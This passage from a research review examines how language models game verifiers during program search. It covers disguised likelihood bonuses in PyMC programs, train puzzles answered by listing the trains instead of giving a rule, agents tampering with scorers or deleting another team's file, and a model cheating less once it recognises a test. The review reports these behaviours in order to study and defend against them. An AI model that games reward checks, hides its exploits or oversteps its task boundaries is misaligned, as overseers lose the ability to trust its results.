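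The figures include only the lowest and highest results, so they don't show how much better free search was on a typical trace. The agent's result is especially uncertain, since the appendix gives improvements of 36.4% to 46.8% for what seems to be the same experiment. The comparison also omits Vulcan's cache rules, because Dwivedula and colleagues tested them on other traces. The evidence that Vulcan avoids the drawbacks of a narrow interface comes mainly from another task, renting cloud computers.

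### Results in three domains

Cloud companies sell spare capacity, called spot machines, for as little as one-eleventh of the normal price, but they can take a machine back at any time. For a job with a deadline, a scheduler must decide at each step whether to use a spot machine, pay the normal price or wait. A VALUE function can make this choice by returning one of three numbers.

Vulcan and an unrestricted search each had 100 iterations. Across 21,600 simulated jobs, Vulcan's scheduler saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple greedy rule, and the best scheduler from the unrestricted search saved $4.31. Vulcan's saving was almost 4.9 times that of the best hand-written scheduler. Vulcan's search cost $11 in model calls and took two and a half hours.

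The restriction may have helped here, since the model could use every attempt to improve the decision instead of the code around it. The listeners helped too, by letting the scheduler recognise when spot machines were scarce and switch to normal ones sooner. Without them, the saving was about 2.6 times smaller. However, the comparison appears to rest on one search of each kind, and Oved and colleagues showed how much such searches can vary from run to run.

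In a harder version, the scheduler could also move a job between regions, and there Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search. A VALUE function first determined whether to move, and a RANK function then chose where, so the decision to move could not depend on how attractive any particular region was. The 7% gap is probably the study's clearest measurement of how much a reasonable restriction reduces savings, although here too a different run might have given a different number.

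For cache eviction, Vulcan searched for a separate rule for each of 32 combinations of trace, cache size and object size. Its rules beat all nine strong existing methods in two cases and were among the top three in 13. On one Twitter trace with a small cache, Vulcan's rule had a miss rate of 35.4%, compared with 73.4% for SIEVE, a well-known rule. The final test used the whole trace, including the first million requests, which the search had used to score candidates.

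Vulcan's rules achieved better hit rates but ran more slowly, and the score did not include running time. Simulations with these rules took on average 13.4 times as long as with FIFO, while SIEVE took only 1.1 times as long. Anvil cannot prevent this, because a slow function can still be safe. The 100-second limit excluded only the slowest candidates. For one of the rules, comparing only five randomly chosen objects at each eviction reduced the running time from 15 times that of FIFO to 5 times, with little effect on misses.

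The last task was to decide which pages of memory to move from a slow store to a fast one. The search ran on an emulator, where the score was the speed of a single program. On real hardware, the resulting RANK function made that program 14.2% faster than the hand-written method ARMS did, and it matched ARMS on the other programs in the test. But a function developed for a graph-analysis program reached only 96% of ARMS's performance on it. Dwivedula and colleagues suspect that the program jumps between pages in patterns that a function scoring each page separately cannot capture.

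## Probabilistic programs that inflate their own likelihood

Anvil guarantees that a cache rule runs safely, but not that its score is right. For probabilistic programs, a restricted language can guarantee something about the score. A probabilistic program is a statistical model written as code, and running it calculates how probable some data are under that model. If a search rewards programs for assigning the data high probability, each candidate program calculates part of its own score.

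### Sample, observe and score

Probabilistic languages typically have three operations for this. `sample` draws an unknown quantity, such as the bias of a coin, at random from a distribution. `observe` multiplies the program's likelihood by the probability that a distribution gives to a data point. `score` multiplies the likelihood by any number the programmer chooses. In practice the languages work with logarithms, so `observe` and `score` add to a running total.

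Suppose a program samples p uniformly between 0 and 1 and then observes three coin flips, each with probability p of heads. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the three flips averaged over all values of p. For three heads it is the average of p³, which is 1/4. For two heads and then a tail it is the average of p²(1 − p), which is 1/12. Of the eight possible sequences, the two with identical flips each have probability 1/4 and the other six each have probability 1/12, so the total is 2 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/12 = 1.

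Marginal likelihood is a sensible reward because the total probability is fixed. A program can make some data more probable only by making other data less probable, so a vague model that allows everything scores badly. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) describes a search for programs with high marginal likelihood. In *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a language model proposes programs in NumPyro, a probabilistic programming library, and the system estimates the marginal likelihood of each.

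The `score` operation has legitimate uses. In PyMC, a popular Python library, it is called `Potential`, and the documentation shows how to use it to discourage certain parameter values or to define a custom prior, the distribution of a parameter before any data come in. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant is harmless in ordinary statistics, because doubling it for every value of p does not change which values are more plausible than others. Stan, another widely used probabilistic language, therefore requires a model to be correct only up to a constant. When the likelihood is the reward, however, doubling it increases the reward.

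### Programs whose probabilities add up to more than 1

In *Likelihood hacking in probabilistic program synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) define a program as likelihood hacking if Z(y), the marginal likelihood it reports for data y, does not sum to 1 over all possible data. For real-valued data, the sum becomes an integral. A program also counts as hacking if the total differs from 1 for only some values of its other inputs, such as the predictors in a regression.

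The table shows what several programs report for a single coin flip. All of them treat the coin as fair except one, which copies the result.

| Program | Z(heads) | Z(tails) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes the flip once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Observes the flip and adds a score of log 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Observes the flip under the sum of two fair-coin distributions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sets the coin's bias to match the flip, then observes the flip | 1 | 1 | 2 |
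| Observes the flip twice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With the added log 2, the program scores heads and tails as if each had probability 1. It still models the coin as fair and predicts no better than before. Suppose the real coin lands heads 70% of the time. The correct model scores an average of 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61 per flip, and the fair-coin model without the added term scores −0.69. With the added term, the fair-coin model scores 0, so a search would rank it above the correct model.

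Adding two distributions resembles a mixture, which is a legitimate way to combine models. A mixture gives each distribution a weight, such as one half, and the weights add up to 1. Plain addition omits the weights, so the total probability is 2 instead of 1.

Using the data twice lowers the score for coin flips, because squaring a probability makes it smaller. With real-valued data it can raise the score, because a probability density can exceed 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak, so observing a point there twice gives about 16. The squared density integrates to 2.8 over all possible data. With a standard deviation of 1, the integral is 0.28, and using the data twice lowers the score everywhere. Both programs meet the definition of hacking, but only the first can raise its score this way.

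Copying the data is harder to notice because it doesn't produce a suspiciously high score. If a program sets the bias to match each of three flips, all eight possible sequences have a reported probability of 1, so the probabilities add up to 8 instead of 1. The log score is still 0, the same as for a perfect prediction.

### What turned up during training

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to write PyMC programs for three coin flips. Each training step requested 800 programs, 160 for each of five prompts. The evaluator scored all the programs for a prompt on the same three flips. The reward was the log of the marginal likelihood, which the evaluator estimated using sequential Monte Carlo with a population of 500 random samples. The training algorithm was group-based, as is common in RLVR. Two runs completed 29 and 28 steps.

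A program that does not inflate its likelihood cannot receive a reward above 0, because no sequence of flips has a probability above 1. Some programs received between +7 and +20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The experimenters capped the reward at +20. A reward of +7 corresponds to a "probability" of about 1,100, and +20 to about 485 million. Every program that received more than +3 contained a `Potential` term.

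The simplest of these terms was a constant 9.21, which multiplies the likelihood by 10,000 whatever the data are. The program earned +8.39, so it would have earned −0.82 without the term. Another program labelled its term "regularisation", the usual name for a penalty that keeps a model's parameters from becoming too extreme. For a coin with bias p, the term was

−10 × log(|p − 0.5| + 0.000001).

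Since p is always within 0.5 of 0.5, this adds at least 6.9 to the log likelihood for every possible p. Other exploits had names such as "smoothness" or "bias_prior", so a reviewer skimming the code could easily mistake them for normal modelling practice. The names are only weak evidence that the model was hiding anything, because legitimate programs use the same names for similar-looking terms.

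The two runs produced 34,564 valid programs, of which 1,410 (4.1%) contained a `Potential` and 106 (0.3%) earned a positive reward. To test for hacking directly, Karwowski and colleagues estimated the likelihood of each of the eight possible sequences and summed the results. They flagged a program if the log of the sum was more than 0.05 away from 0, a margin that allows for estimation error. Both runs had a failure by step 5.

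These checks ran only every five steps and covered 5 to 10 programs each. At step 5, one program out of eight failed in each run. The highest failure rate in any check was 12.5% in one run and 20% in the other, but 12.5% can be a single program out of eight. If 4% of all programs were hacking, a sample of eight would include at least one of them 28% of the time. The checks therefore show that hacking appeared early, but they provide little evidence of how common it was.

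It is also unclear how much the training contributed. A simple classifier flagged 0.8% of 1,400 programs from seven untrained models, but Qwen3-4B was not one of them, and the classifier covered more than `Potential` terms. A larger audit of six runs without any protection found 11 hacking programs among 961, or 1.1%, close to the untrained rate. One published exploit, with a reward of +7.62, comes from step 0, presumably before training had changed the model. Another reached the cap at step 1. At a rate of 0.8%, a single step of 800 programs would contain about six exploits, so sampling alone could have produced them.

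In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote Stan programs that predict a number y from a number x. The reward was the average log likelihood of held-out data points. One program added the sum of the squared prediction errors to the log likelihood, whereas an ordinary regression subtracts them. Worse predictions therefore increased its reward, which was 1,841.57, compared with an average of −2.86.

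Training did not make such programs dominant. The model came to produce mostly correct programs with ordinary scores, and its output became so repetitive that only about 5% of its programs were distinct. The share of groups containing a hacking program seemed to rise slightly, but the confidence interval for the trend included zero. The prompts may also have suggested exploits to the model. Karwowski and colleagues kept high-scoring exploits out of the examples, but one example, introduced as a compact "high-score pattern", scored the data twice. A later program that did the same was therefore hardly an independent discovery.

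### Three rules and a proof

Karwowski and colleagues define a small language in which likelihood hacking is impossible. It differs from an ordinary probabilistic language by three rules.

| Rule | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| A program uses each data point exactly once, in `observe` | Double use, ignored data, parameters copied from the data |
| There is no `score` operation | Bonuses, including those disguised as regularisation |
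| A program cannot add distributions without weights | Distributions whose total is not 1 |

Once a program has observed a data point, it may use the value in any way. Suppose a program gives the first of two coin flips a 60% chance of heads and the second a 90% chance of matching the first. The probabilities are 0.54 for two heads, 0.06 for heads then tails, 0.04 for tails then heads and 0.36 for two tails, which add up to 1. The probabilities for the second flip depend on the first flip, but they add up to 1 whether the first is heads or tails.

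The proof extends this reasoning to every program in the language by induction, starting with the smallest. A program that only samples or returns a value has no data and a total of 1. A program that observes a single data point also has a total of 1, because the language allows only proper distributions.

If a program runs part A and then part B, and each part has a total of 1, then the whole program also has a total of 1. The parts share no data points, because each point can be used only once. Whatever A's data and the result it passes on, the likelihoods over all of B's possible data add up to 1. Summing over B's data therefore leaves only A's likelihoods, which also add up to 1. A program can also choose between two branches, with probabilities w and 1 − w. Both branches must observe the same data points, so if each has a total of 1, the combined total is w + (1 − w) = 1. Every program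 in the language consists of such steps, so none of them can hack.

The fixed total also gives the score a clear meaning. Let h(y) be the true probability of data y and q(y) the probability according to the program. The average score on new data is

Σ h(y) log q(y) = Σ h(y) log h(y) − KL(h‖q),

where KL(h‖q) = Σ h(y) log(h(y)/q(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from h. The first term on the right does not depend on the program, so the program with the highest average score is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the first term is −0.61. The fair-coin model earns −0.69, so its divergence is 0.08.

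When q totals 1, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals h. The argument fails without that condition. For the fair-coin model with the added log 2, the same formula gives a "divergence" of −0.61, and larger bonuses lower it without limit.

The argument concerns the average score on new data, but the coin-flip training used the score on the training data. A program that gives probability 1 to the observed sequence of three flips and 0 to the other seven follows all the rules. Its reward is 0, the highest possible for a program whose probabilities sum to 1, but it has only memorised the data. The safe language does not prevent this overfitting, so the evaluator still needs held-out data.

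### Checkers for PyMC and Stan

Checking that a program is valid does not enforce these rules. *RefineStat* (2025) uses constrained decoding to help a small model write valid probabilistic programs, but a valid PyMC program can still contain a `Potential`.

SafePyMC, one of two checkers by Karwowski and colleagues, inspects a PyMC model before the evaluator scores it. It rejects `Potential` terms, unrestricted custom distributions and models that do not observe the supplied data. In a test, it rejected 20 selected exploits and accepted an honest program. Of 37,339 valid programs from training, 116 had earned positive rewards, and SafePyMC rejected all 116.

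One honest program is too small a sample to estimate how often SafePyMC rejects good models. The 20 exploits were also an easy test, because they came from the highest-scoring programs and banning `Potential` was enough to catch them all. Python lets a program change its own objects while it runs, so no such check on PyMC can be complete.

Stan's stricter syntax allows stronger guarantees. SafeStan, the other checker, bans `target +=`, which adds an arbitrary term to the log likelihood. It accepts only Stan's built-in distributions, and it requires a program to observe each protected data variable exactly once before using it elsewhere.

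Karwowski and colleagues used a lightweight version of SafeStan in a 12-step training run. They first translated each PyMC program into Stan and did not enable the full compiler check. Of 4,800 programs, 250 failed to run, and the rest could all be translated. Eight received a penalty. Five of these only mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment, which cannot affect the score. The other three changed the log likelihood directly or made a decision based on unobserved data. A program that could not be translated would have kept its reward, so a model could in principle have escaped the check by using features the translator doesn't support.

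In another 12-step run, GPT-5.2 judged the programs instead. It labelled five of 9,203 as likelihood hacking, but only the three verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8 led to a penalty. One of the penalised programs added log(1 + exp(−d × n)) to the log likelihood, where d is the number of flips. With d = 3 and n at least 1, this is no more than 0.049, just inside the 0.05 margin of the numerical check. A judge that reads code can therefore catch a bonus too small for the numerical check to flag.

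An audit found no hacking in 638 programs sampled from three runs with one of these protections, compared with 11 in 961 without. If the true rate had been 1.1% in both groups, the chance of finding none in 638 programs would have been less than 0.1%. For the runs with SafeStan alone, the sample was 218 programs and that chance is about 8%.

Even so, the penalties probably explain only part of the difference. A penalty discourages an exploit only after the model has produced it, and just eight programs in the SafeStan run and three in the judge's run were penalized. About 4% of valid programs in the longer unprotected runs contained a `Potential`. At that rate, the SafeStan run would have had about 180, so something else about the runs must have differed. In the abstract, Karwowski and colleagues credit SafeStan with preventing hacking under training pressure, but in the text they conclude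 only that the checks can be built into training and reject programs there. The proof is much better evidence for the safe language than these runs.

### The cost in lost models

Statisticians use the banned features for good reasons, so Karwowski and colleagues tested how many existing models fit the rules. They collected 1,163 different Stan models from public sources, had a language model try to translate each into SafeStan, and ran the original and translated versions to confirm that the results matched. Of the 1,163 models, 315 needed no change and 406 needed only mechanical changes, for a total of 62%.

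The share depends a lot on the source. It was 88% for a large set of case studies by the statistician Michael Betancourt and 49% for PosteriorDB, a curated collection for testing statistical software. Without Betancourt's case studies, the overall share would be 53%.

The most common obstacle, in 164 models, was a flat prior, which gives every real number the same density. Its total probability is infinite, so the marginal likelihood has no meaning. For example, suppose the prior density of a mean μ is c everywhere, and y follows a normal distribution centered on μ. The program then returns a marginal likelihood of c for every possible y, and the programmer can choose c. A very wide prior with a total probability of 1 fixes this, but its width affects the score. For typical data, making an already very wide prior ten times wider lowers the marginal likelihood almost tenfold.

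Another 40 models needed a mixture, which Stan programmers usually write with `target +=`. A built-in mixture operation would make that unnecessary. With both changes, the projected total rises to 925 models, or 79.5%. Many of the remaining models need special likelihood calculations, such as those for hidden states or for survival data in which some patients were still alive when the study ended.

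Some of the mechanical changes would not be safe in a search. In one example from the translation instructions, a model calculates the mean of the data before observing them, which SafeStan forbids, so the translated version calculates it from a second, unprotected copy of the data. This is fine for a statistician with no reason to cheat, but if a search let candidates request such a copy, they could again set their parameters to match the data. The evaluator therefore has to fix the inputs in advance, and the share of models that fit a real search may be lower than 62%.

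The study also does not measure how much worse the best model found under these rules would be. That would require comparing restricted and unrestricted searches on held-out data, as was done for cloud schedulers with Vulcan and an unrestricted search. The unrestricted search would need an independent way to score its models, since their own likelihoods could not be trusted.

### Correct totals with misleading scores

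The proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but ordinary floating-point numbers stop at about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and anything larger becomes infinity. Karwowski and colleagues point out that type-checking a program cannot prevent such numerical failures.

Rounded data cause a problem even with exact arithmetic. Suppose a program models daily rainfall, and many days are recorded as exactly 0. The program could use a mixture that puts 1% of the probability into a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of a billionth. The density at 0 is then about 4 million, so each dry day adds about 15 to the log score, while every other day loses only 0.01. A narrower curve would add even more. The total probability is still 1, and the program follows all three rules.

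The link between score and divergence assumes that the data have a density, which is false if any single value has positive probability. The evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring each rounded value as an interval. For a recorded value of 0, for example, it would use the probability of rainfall below 0.05 millimetres, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

Most realistic models are too complex for an exact marginal likelihood, so the evaluator must approximate it. In *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, Xu (2026) studied a method that asks a language model for many probabilistic programs and weights each by an estimate of its marginal likelihood. Xu tested it on a standard model of effects in eight schools, written in two ways. One program draws each school's effect from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The other draws a number from a standard bell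 curve, multiplies it by τ and adds μ.

Both programs describe the same model, so their true marginal likelihoods are identical. But under a common approximation, the second program received 6.1 times the weight of the first. With an approximation closer to the one the method uses, the ratio was still 1.9. For a model with 64 groups, the common approximation gave a ratio of 31.9. For some other models, the first way of writing the model received more weight. The six language models that Xu tested also differed in how often they wrote a model the first way, from always to never.

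These estimates are lower bounds, so they cannot make a model look better than it is, but they can still make the better of two models lose. In the eight-schools case, the first program's estimate was −32.12 even with 2,000 samples per estimate, while the true value was −31.31. A rival model with a true value of −31.7 and an accurate estimate would win, although the data support it less. To fix this, Xu generates alternative versions of each program from templates, verifies that they are equivalent, and uses the highest estimate. This changes only the evaluator, so the language model can still write the program either way.

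Sequential Monte Carlo, which the coin-flip experiment used, can also overestimate the likelihood, so a search may select programs whose estimates are too high by chance. Scoring the selected programs again with new random numbers would expose most of these, but not a program whose estimate is too high every time.

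## Logic rules that list the answers

A logical rule, like a probabilistic program, can earn the highest possible reward on its training data by memorising it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates the two groups. Some models just listed the eastbound trains, and a common kind of verifier accepts such a list.

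### A rule and a list

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark with 20 levels of difficulty. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars, for example by colour, and gives each train's direction. The model must write a short rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. The rule should capture a pattern in the trains' attributes.

In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct rule is

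`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

Here `:-` means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and capital letters stand for any object. A train T therefore goes east if it has a car C and C is red. The exploit is

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

Extensional verification checks only whether an answer gives the right labels for the examples in the puzzle. The rule and the list both do, so both pass. They differ only on trains outside the puzzle. If a third train has a red car, the rule labels it eastbound, but the list has no entry for it.

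Helff and colleagues add a second check, which they call isomorphic verification. The evaluator renames every train and car but leaves their attributes alone, so the logic of the puzzle stays the same. In the example, train0 becomes t1 and its red car becomes c1, while train1 becomes t2 and its blue car becomes c2. The rule still sends t1 east because it has a red car, so it passes again. The list still refers to train0, which no longer exists, so it gives t1 no label and fails. Comparing each answer with a stored solution would not work well, because the same rule can be written in many ways, such as with its conditions in a different order.

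An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones. The test requires only the answer, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models without seeing their weights or reasoning.

### Which models took the shortcut

Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once. None of the eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced a single shortcut. GPT-5 mini, which they classify as trained with RLVR, produced 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. (Their detailed counts differ from these totals by one.)

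GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model in the test, produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts. In the detailed counts, the other models produced 4 on the easier levels and 128 on the harder ones, so GPT-5 nano alone doesn't explain why shortcuts were more common on the harder levels.

The table covers the 250 puzzles on the five hardest levels. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the success rate that extensional verification would give.

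| Model | Passed both checks | Shortcuts | Apparent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano would look like the best of these models under extensional verification alone, although it solved the fewest puzzles. Only about 4% of its accepted answers also passed the renaming test. A search that sampled GPT-5 nano many times and kept any output that passed extensional verification would mostly collect rules that list the answers.

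More reasoning effort helped GPT-5 mini find more rules, but it also led to more shortcuts. At low effort, the model failed about 230 of the hardest puzzles and never took the shortcut. At high effort, it failed about 140 and took the shortcut on 59 of them. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding ways to satisfy the verifier. The model may also submit its first plausible rule without checking it when effort is low, and so never discover that it needs something else.

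The difference between kinds of training is less clear than it looks from the zeros. OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which ones used RLVR. Olmo-3 7B and Olmo-3 32B, which are known to have been trained with RLVR, produced no shortcuts either. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, produced 13. The Ministral models wrote valid logic only about half the time, which left them fewer chances to exploit the verifier.

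### Training with each verifier

To test whether the verifier can cause the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps each. The two runs differed only in the reward, which came from extensional verification for one copy and isomorphic verification for the other. They measured both rewards throughout each run, each with a maximum of 10.

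In the run with extensional verification, the extensional and isomorphic rewards rose together until about step 250. After that the extensional reward kept rising while the isomorphic one levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with isomorphic verification, the gap stayed close to zero. Only the verifier differed between the runs, so this is much better evidence than the comparison of finished models, but there was only one run of each kind, with one fairly small model.

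Listing the answers works on every puzzle, however hard, so training can make this error more common. The same is true of the wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem in the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues.

The renaming check is an inexpensive repair. It needs no new puzzles, and it does not restrict what the model can write.

### What a grammar could block

Helff and colleagues did not try to prevent the lists with a grammar, but their examples show what one would have to exclude. A first attempt might require every statement to have an "if" part, which would ban bare facts such as `eastbound(train0)`. This blocks the open list, which GPT-5 mini wrote for one puzzle with ten eastbound trains. It would not have blocked an answer from GPT-5 with this form:

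`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ...; has_car(T,car10_1).`

The semicolons mean "or", so a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on. The answer is a list written in the form of a rule. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that training may encourage models to hide their shortcuts. But the task requires a rule, so the model may just have been putting its list into that form, and we can't tell from the answer alone which explanation is right.

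A stricter grammar could ban the names of trains and cars and allow only variables and attribute values such as `red`. Both kinds of list would then be impossible to write. The ban should do little harm in these puzzles, because a pattern in the attributes never needs the name of a particular train. With real data, the designer would also have to look for attributes that work as names, such as serial numbers or exact times.

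Blocking a list does not make the model find the rule. If the model has written `eastbound(` and would continue with `train0`, grammar-constrained decoding forces it to write a variable instead. It might then produce

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C).`

This rule classifies every train with a car as eastbound, including train1, so the verifier rejects it. The rejection is still an improvement because the search can continue instead of stopping at a false solution.

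An answer without object names always passes the renaming test if it passes the original one, because renaming changes nothing it refers to. The grammar is slightly stricter than the renaming test, since it also rejects a good rule that mentions a train unnecessarily. If the new names are predictable, for example if train0 always becomes t1, a model could learn to list both names. Randomly shuffling the existing names among the trains would prevent this, because train0 might then be a westbound train.

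### Rules that fit only the trains in the puzzle

A model can also memorise the trains without naming them. Suppose that each train has one car:

| Train | Car | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | Red, short, carries a barrel | East |
| train1 | Blue, short, carries a box | West |
| train2 | Red, long, carries a box | East |
| train3 | Green, long, carries a barrel | West |

The intended rule is that trains with a red car go east. But a model could write that a train goes east if its car is red and short and carries a barrel, or if its car is red and long and carries a box. Each half of this answer describes exactly one eastbound train. The answer labels all four trains correctly and contains no object names, so it satisfies the strict grammar and stays correct however the objects are renamed.

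The answer fails on new trains. For example, a train with a short red car carrying a box should go east, but neither part of the answer covers it. If length and load vary evenly and independently, the answer misses half of all new trains with a red car, so the chance that it labels all ten of ten new eastbound trains correctly is 1 in 1,024.

| Answer | Extensional verification | No bare facts | No object names | Renaming | New trains |
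|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open list | Passes | Blocked | Blocked | Fails | Fails |
| List in the form of a rule | Passes | Passes | Blocked | Fails | Fails |
| Attribute combinations | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Usually fails |
| Intended rule | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Helff and colleagues count an answer as correct if it passes the renaming test, so their accuracy figures could include some answers of this kind. The training experiment could not reveal them either, because such an answer passes both verifiers and raises both rewards equally, so the gap stays at zero. The models may not have written many of them, since finding a set of distinguishing attributes for every train takes more work than copying a list of names.

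A grammar could make these answers harder to write by limiting the number of alternatives joined by "or". Describing each of ten different-looking eastbound trains separately takes ten alternatives, so a limit of three would exclude that answer. But the limit would also exclude any intended rule that needs four, and rules for hard puzzles may well be long. Even a short rule can be wrong. In the two-train example, "has no blue car" fits just as well as "has a red car", and only a train of another colour can distinguish them.

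Testing a rule on new trains also requires knowing which way those trains go. A benchmark that builds its puzzles from a known rule can generate and label as many new trains as it needs, but a scientist looking for an unknown rule in real data has to set some observations aside or collect more. Renaming is therefore most useful as a first check, because it uses up no data and still catches rules that list the answers.

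### Learning what the grader rewards

A model could list the eastbound trains for at least two reasons. It might have learned a habit that earned rewards in training, or it might work out what the verifier checks and write whatever passes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studies the second possibility. The paper calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 because stray metadata describes a grader that rewards even numbers.

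Telling a model in a prompt what the grader rewards is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented articles, papers and textbook pages. In one experiment, the documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over ordinary loops.

If the model then writes more list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them. The documents therefore attributed the opposite preference to someone else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. A second copy of the model received documents with the two preferences swapped. The grader gap is the rate of list comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader wants them, minus the rate in the copy that believes the grader wants loops. If the rates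 are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it could not finish the task without the tool. Whether the model kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded in the late version than in the early one.

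Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit evaluators. This training had raised gpt-oss-120b's grader gap from 33 to 86 points. It had raised Kimi K2.5's gap much less, which agreed with Redwood Research's view that this model had learned the behaviour less thoroughly.

These results make it plausible, but do not show, that RLVR taught some models to think about the verifier in the train puzzles. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can exploit an evaluator without reasoning about it, for example by always skipping difficult tests. Listing the trains could be a habit of the same kind. The puzzle's instructions also state most of the check, that the answer must cover every eastbound train and no westbound ones, so a model needs little guesswork to work out what earns the reward.

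Their method could help settle this. One copy of a model could be given documents that describe logic-puzzle graders as testing rules only on the given examples, and another copy could be given documents that describe them as testing rules on new trains. If only the first copy wrote lists, its beliefs about the grader would be the likely cause.

### Lower cheating rates in newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models than the GPT-5 models in the train study, and these exploit evaluators less often in at least one independent test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test material private so that developers cannot train on it.

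*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using.

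| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Chance can hardly explain a difference between 4% and 50%, however. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

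A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also exploited a weak grader in a separate programming task. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that rarely cheats in a test will rarely cheat elsewhere.

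The instructions also matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. The train puzzles are similar because the model can see every label that extensional verification will check.

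Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In evolutionary search, one accepted list of trains could therefore lead the model to write more of them, and including a rejected list in the prompt as a warning might do the same.

Gray Swan's results therefore make it likely that the newest models would list fewer trains than GPT-5 mini did. This is not certain, because Gray Swan tests agents that can delete files or tamper with a scorer, whereas the train puzzles require only one written answer. Even if the newest models rarely listed trains, extensional verification would not be safe for guided search, because the search makes many attempts at each puzzle, and a list would be the only passing answer to a puzzle the model cannot solve.

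Adding new trains to each puzzle would directly test whether the accepted rules hold beyond the examples. This would be affordable, since Helff and colleagues spent about $103 to run GPT-5 on all 1,000 puzzles.

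## Plans that pass a validator

A planning problem includes its own rules, so a computer can check completely whether a plan obeys them. This isn't possible with the train puzzles, where a logic rule can fit every train in the puzzle and fail on the next one because the pattern isn't given. A planning model lists objects, facts about them that can be true or false, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds.

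Researchers usually write these models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file describes the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A program called a planner can then search for a plan. A validator, such as the widely used VAL, simulates a finished plan step by step, checking each action's preconditions before applying its effects, and checks the goal at the end.

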